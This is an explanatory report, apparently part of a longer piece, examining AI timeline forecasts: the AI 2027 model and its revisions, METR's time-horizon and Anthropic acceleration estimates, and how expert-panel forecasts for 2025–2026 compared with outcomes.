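A programming error exaggerated the effect. If AI's speed-up of research rose from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, it should have been 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported that the error had made the median about nine months too early. The same formula probably explains another oddity that titotal had noticed. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, though Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

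titotal also objected to how the forecast handled RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past scores, which pointed to 2026 for reaching the level of the best human, but their simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fitted curve also needed an assumed maximum score, because an unconstrained fit showed AI levelling off almost immediately. Lifland defended the assumption on the grounds that existing solutions to the tasks already scored twice as high as that fit allowed. He agreed, though, that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out altogether.

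With this method, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. The forecasters then adjusted for influences outside the model, such as politics and the economy, which moved their final medians to 2028, 2030 and 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which discusses FutureSearch's estimates, explains that a model can hardly include every factor that might cause a delay.

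### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff forecast uses the same speed-up idea. Suppose that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take human researchers four years. If AI makes research 8.5 times faster, the same work takes less than six months. If the new AI researchers then make progress 25 times faster, another four years' worth of work takes about two months. The four years and the 25 are made up for illustration. Speed-ups like these are how the scenario fits decades of human research into 2027.

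The speed-up is meant to include time spent waiting for experiments, so it should be much smaller than the speed-up in writing code. It cannot continue forever, because each improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder to find.

In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues were much less sure about this part than about 2025 and 2026, which they based largely on existing trends. They thought it might happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take from ten weeks to five years. Even if a superhuman coder had arrived on the scenario's schedule, superintelligence might have come as late as the early 2030s.

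Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland and Jurkovic's figures for a superhuman coder would make overall progress three to five times as fast, assuming, as they do, that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

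### The extrapolation from November 2026

The basic calculation is easy to repeat with METR's latest figures. Going from 27 hours to a work month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and going to a work year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

| Target horizon at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
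| One work year (2,000 hours) | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The recent growth rate may not last, so the slower one is worth considering. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, or double every 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

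An error in the starting horizon matters less than the choice of doubling time. If the true horizon were 2.3 times higher or lower than 27 hours, the dates would move by about four months at the faster rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would move them more. Lifland and Jurkovic, citing METR, put the horizon at 80% success about five times lower than at 50%, which adds eight months. For Claude Opus 4.5 the gap was nearly 11-fold, which would add a year.

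None of these dates is a date for AGI, because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to AGI. Lifland and Jurkovic could not agree on one even for coding, and AGI covers far more. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's tasks are limited to programming and AI research, so a model could reach a horizon of a year without being able to run a sales team.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes long jobs difficult. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every answer, the AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a single mistake. METR has started to test judgement, with much weaker results. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated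 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

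If the time horizon of AI agents stays ten times shorter on real research than on METR's tasks, they will reach any given horizon about a year later on real research at the current pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. OpenAI's figures for overall success look better. In March, its agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they exceeded that rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

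## How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Its authors moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. They also changed which milestone they emphasised, so a list of their headline dates can mislead.

| Revision | Milestone | Author | Old median | New median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | Slower progress than in the scenario |
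| December 2025 | AGI | Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | The group | – | Slightly earlier | New ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

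The old medians in the first two rows date from April 2025. "AGI" here means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts far more before the scenario than they have since. AI Futures Project traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, when he joined OpenAI. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, partly because he thought people who go into AI safety are inclined to expect AI soon. The earliest figures are rough because Kokotajlo had only given a 30% chance by 2040, and the group later guessed his median from that.

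### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to around 2030 in November, when he wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's changes had more to do with modelling. He moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, after correcting the original model and seeing evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down ("downlift"). In November he moved to 2035 because of early results from a new model, which the group released on 31 December as the AI Futures Model.

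The new model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation an automated coder would need. It then simulated how AI would speed up research from that point to superintelligence. Lifland put the automated coder 1.5 years later than the model's date. He put AGI 1.5 years earlier than the model's date, because the model left out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy. Together, these adjustments shorten the time between the two milestones by three years, a large correction given that the model was built partly to estimate that interval.

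### How newspapers reported the change

Several newspapers presented the December model as a prediction that had been postponed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian article based on the Guardian's, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that their new date for superintelligence was 2034.

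In late January, the group published a correction objecting that some articles implied it had once been confident about 2027. Newspapers had also compared the scenario's year, which was Kokotajlo's mode, with a different kind of figure from the new model. They attributed that figure to Kokotajlo, although the model's website used Lifland's settings by default. The group accepted that the comparison was tricky, because it had not reported its old medians or new mode very prominently.

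The newspapers were right that the authors now expected AGI later, but they exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The delay looks like six years only if the story's date for superintelligence, early 2028, is compared with the later date of 2034.

The 2034 date probably came from running the model once with every input at Lifland's median value. That date can differ from the median of many runs with varied inputs, and here the two were far apart. Lifland's 1.5-year adjustment implies that the model's median for AGI was about mid-2036, later than the website's date for superintelligence. So even a reader who knew whose settings the website used could have taken the wrong date from it.

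### Earlier dates in April 2026

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates for an automated coder forward by more than a year. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the new version showed faster growth in time horizons. Three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one.

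A simple calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes matters. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon in November 2025 and keeps the doubling time constant:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 75 months (early 2032) | 55 months (mid-2030) |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 67 months (mid-2031) | 48 months (late 2029) |

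These dates are later than Kokotajlo's because his model also accounts for an accelerating trend and AI's help with research. But the table suggests that most of the revision came from evidence. The faster doubling time, which Kokotajlo based on METR's measurements, brings the date forward by 18 to 21 months, compared with six to nine months for the lower requirement, which was a judgement. The definition of an automated coder did not change.

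### The uplift model of August 2026

By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also still disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate. The group now preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

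An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the amount above 1. It assumes that this amount, uplift − 1, doubles at regular intervals:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂ [(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. Going from 2x to 20x means that uplift − 1 grows from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

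| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift to 32x, the typical value in the group's full model, adds only about four months to the forecast. This low sensitivity to the target is the main advantage over time horizons, where forecasters' targets for a superhuman coder had differed by a factor of 80. The present uplift matters much more, especially if it is close to 1x, because getting from 1.04x to 2x takes more doublings than getting from 2x to 20x.

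Present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04x comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher average of 4x in an internal survey in April. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. Redwood thinks that is very unlikely.

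The same surveys are the main evidence for how fast uplift is growing. In seven months the staff's answers went from 1.25x to 4x, so uplift − 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was better than the company's long-term trend would predict. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, who both thought growth was slower.

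Lifland and colleagues say that exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time only if it was getting worse. That is true if staff always overstate uplift − 1 by the same factor, but enthusiasm for a striking new model could easily make the exaggeration worse. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Kokotajlo's slower doubling time is therefore easier to defend than the one from the surveys.

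The group combined three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and revenue. For the revenue method, it noted that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It extended this relationship to the revenue it would expect of a company with an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its guesses.

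Halstead trusted the combined model less. He lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%. Lifland also set his dates later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

From August onwards, the group also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. It had not been clear about this before, and some members had already been assuming it. Anyone who had allowed for government intervention would give an earlier date under the new condition, even without new evidence about AI.

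### How closely events followed the scenario

The authors also check their dates by comparing events with the scenario. If AI is progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted, they can stretch the rest of the timetable in proportion. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

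In August the group estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. It had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the rise from 65% is not purely a sign of faster progress. Its biggest error was about public attention, as the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase in how much people cared about AI. The scenario had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened.

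The group calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after April 2025, since 20 ÷ 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 ÷ 0.6 is about 33. The full range of 70–90% gives dates from February to August 2027.

The method assumes that one percentage applies to the whole timetable. That is doubtful, because most of the measures describe growth in benchmarks, spending and revenue, while the scenario's later months depend on AI speeding up research. Uplift, the measure most relevant to those months, was furthest behind.

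### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up

Three months later, the evidence on AI-driven research looked very different. On 5 November, METR published the results of its 11-week study of Anthropic. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, records of its algorithmic progress and computing use, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

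METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

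Unreleased models account for part of this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7x because it includes newer models. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

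METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but this share is much harder to establish than the acceleration. METR saw progress accelerate while Anthropic's staff were using more AI, but it could not observe how fast they would have worked without it. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

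Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because the figure came from informal polls and a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. People still run the research, and METR heard that AI mainly assists them, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

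METR gives two reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, and AI may be improving faster on these than on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, a speed-up of 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

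Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which is about 100 pages long, leaving outsiders little way to check the estimate. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the evidence.

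An AI company about to sell shares to the public might want to seem to be making rapid progress, so there is reason to be suspicious when it controls what outsiders can see. But METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, and it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This makes it less likely that METR was just repeating the company's flattering story.

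### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues published their November update, which converted METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. Taking 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x gives about the same result (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The 1.7x speed-up applies to a company's overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so it is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive.

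In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The new estimate put the company five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than a year earlier, uplift had been the scenario's weakest prediction. Some of that reversal must reflect real progress, but its size also suggests that the earlier estimates, the new one or both were unreliable.

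The group then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
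| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Davidson's model also gives the update's clearest date for superintelligence, about a year away, in late 2027. This date applies only if software improvements can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips.

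The methods agree fairly well, but most rely on data from one company, either through METR's estimate or through Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the company's progress, several of these dates are too early. The self-reported figures, which the group suspects are too optimistic, give the latest date on the list. However, most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

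The February date is the least reliable. To get it, the group kept only the simulated runs that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, and these runs were improbable under its model. In a typical one, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher. When the group also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, the date moved later, because most of the runs that match November alone grow faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x over those months. The group could not confidently explain why its model had been so wrong, so it is hard to know whether the remaining runs describe the future any better.

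How much anyone should revise their dates also depends on which value in METR's range is correct. If it is 1.3x, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.24x. Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, so someone with his expectations would have little reason to change their dates.

The group's forecast changed by more than the difference between the dates, because the later forecast was for a harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo's uplift calculation gave May 2028 for an automated coder, which can write software but may still need people to decide what research to do. In November, he expected AI that could also replace the researchers, and by an earlier date. Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks some people are overreacting to news they could have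 inferred months earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about themselves.

### Other evidence and forecasts from the same weeks

Google DeepMind had reported in October that AI was not significantly speeding up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited the higher score to more computing power and investment.

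Both companies describe people directing research with AI assisting, but they report different changes in the pace of research. Anthropic may be using AI more effectively, or its index may give more weight to the kinds of task where its models have improved most. Google DeepMind's result makes it less likely that heavy use of AI coding tools automatically doubles the speed of research. It is weaker evidence that the first superhuman AI researcher will arrive later, since that date depends on whichever company is fastest.

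Google's leaders have sounded less cautious than the October report. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog post, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that Google was getting onto the "RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called this a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Executives have commercial reasons to make such claims, and neither remark came with measurements like those in the October report.

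Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expected a much longer wait. He gave 2040 as his median for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. Full automation is a much broader milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, so the 13 years between 2027 and 2040 exaggerate the disagreement. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland's group gives 35–65% for a similar event a year sooner. They still disagree seriously, but they all think such AI could arrive within about two years.

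Patel himself had moved to earlier dates two weeks before the debate. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics, which gives his revision some support that doesn't depend on Anthropic's redacted data. But answers in mathematics, like those to the tasks in Anthropic's index, are unusually easy to check. Decisions about which experiments are worth running are harder to check, and a superhuman AI researcher would have to make them better than the best people in the field.

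## An expert panel whose nearer forecasts have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has several hundred members who disagree widely, whereas the AI Futures Project is a handful of people with broadly similar views about how AI will develop. In spring 2026 the panel's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI. Panel members had also forecast benchmark scores and company revenue for 2025 and 2026. Those forecasts can now be checked, and AI has beaten many of them, in some cases by years. The panel's date for AGI may therefore be too late as well.

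### The panel and its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and sends the panel's members a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly once a month. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. LEAP therefore defines "expert" more broadly than the AI Impacts surveys, which invite only people who publish AI research.

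The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the US public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights the group's answers to match the population. Experts take the task fairly seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

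The first three waves covered AI progress in general, science, and the adoption of AI, and later waves covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the AGI question. Its participants included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed Wave 1.

### The panel's AGI dates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It also has to do so at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

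The word "every" makes the skill standard demanding. A system that outperformed 90% of lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it couldn't outperform 90% of air traffic controllers. The cost limit is much looser. If an accountant's work costs $60 an hour, an AI costing $300 an hour for the same work would qualify, though few firms would replace their accountants with it. AGI in this sense could arrive with little immediate effect on jobs.

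| Group | Chance of AGI before 2100 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | – | 2047 | – |

All the years in the table are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't would move the experts' median to the late 2050s. The institute's June post on the results gives no AGI date for the public. A footnote in the post describes the milestone as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main definition, so someone who reads only the footnote will think the 2050 forecast is for a harder milestone.

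The superforecasters' date is three years earlier than the experts'. In the institute's 2022 tournament it was 14 years later, 2060 against 2046. The order has reversed, but the two definitions differ too much to measure how far either group has moved. Superforecasters also changed their minds more on the one question the institute had asked before, about the impact of AI by 2040. Forecasters rate that impact on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. In nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The same comparison is impossible for AGI because there is no earlier panel date to compare with 2050.

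Asking people to predict a panel's opinion has led to misreported results before. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an earlier question that asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute then reported the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 20% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20%, and readers would think the expert saw a 20% chance of rapid progress.

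The AGI question avoids that mistake by asking for a probability, but panelists are still forecasting how a vote will turn out. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it should therefore answer 2045.

### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several AI forecasts with events in October 2026. Some were his own, and others came from fellow panelists.

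| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% in September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
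| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | Not yet due, possibly too high |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on it in 2030, so the actual score came more than three years earlier than he forecast. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel.

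He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can reach high scores on a benchmark sooner than its early low scores suggest.

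The time-horizon forecasts allow a closer look at what panelists expected. In Wave 8 each group forecast the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 and also the year when it would reach eight hours. Taking the middle of that year gives the doubling time that the two answers imply:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight hours reached in | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 15 months |
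| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Almost 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | More than 7 years |

Together, the experts' median answers imply a slowdown. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so their forecast for 2026 implies that it doubles about every seven months, which is METR's long-run average. Their date for eight hours implies that each doubling after that would take about five times as long. These medians come from separate questions, so there may be no expert who held both views.

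Before the survey closed, METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Recently it has been doubling about twice as fast.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that only company leaders overestimated it, though slightly. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome looks likely to fall within his stated range, but he greatly underestimated progress in the other two.

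Todd chose which forecasts to score and was one of the people scored, which is a reason to discount this conclusion somewhat. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and the finding that nearly everybody's forecasts were too slow supports his view.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline catches underestimates first. If someone forecasts 32% for December and the score reaches 94% in September, the forecast has already failed. A forecast that is too high, such as Todd's $225 billion for revenue, cannot fail until December.

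A different selection can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August it had settled five of its 12 predictions, and four of those had been too optimistic, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so this list is no more representative than Todd's.

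Neither problem is as serious for a survey with questions and a deadline fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. These are their median forecasts:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
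|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% soon afterwards) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (72% soon afterwards) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

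This group was roughly right about benchmarks, though it overestimated one of them. It greatly underestimated revenue, even though most of its members expected AI to advance unusually fast. This was partly because its baseline was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a current baseline and optimistic growth would still have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions on AI, which Open Philanthropy (2023) summarises, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The underestimates that Todd describes come from a period in which AI progress sped up, and the same forecasting habits could produce overestimates if it slowed down.

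### Python code and unsolved mathematics

Forecasts of particular skills in the AI Impacts surveys were wrong by very different amounts. In the summer of 2022, AI researchers expected that around 2027 AI would be able to write simple Python code from a specification and some examples. GitHub Copilot, which wrote short functions from a description, was already on sale at the time, and language models could do the surveyed task routinely by 2023. Some respondents probably didn't know what existing systems could do, which is a different mistake from misjudging the pace of progress.

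Other forecasts look more accurate. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model, without help. AI agents can now do software tasks much longer than these usually are, so the forecasts seem to have been at most a few years too late.

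Their forecast for mathematics was much less accurate. According to Todd, the researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, though formal validation could take several years.

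Several important mathematical results had come earlier in the year. In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

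LEAP's members were closer than the surveyed researchers, but they still underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 its experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

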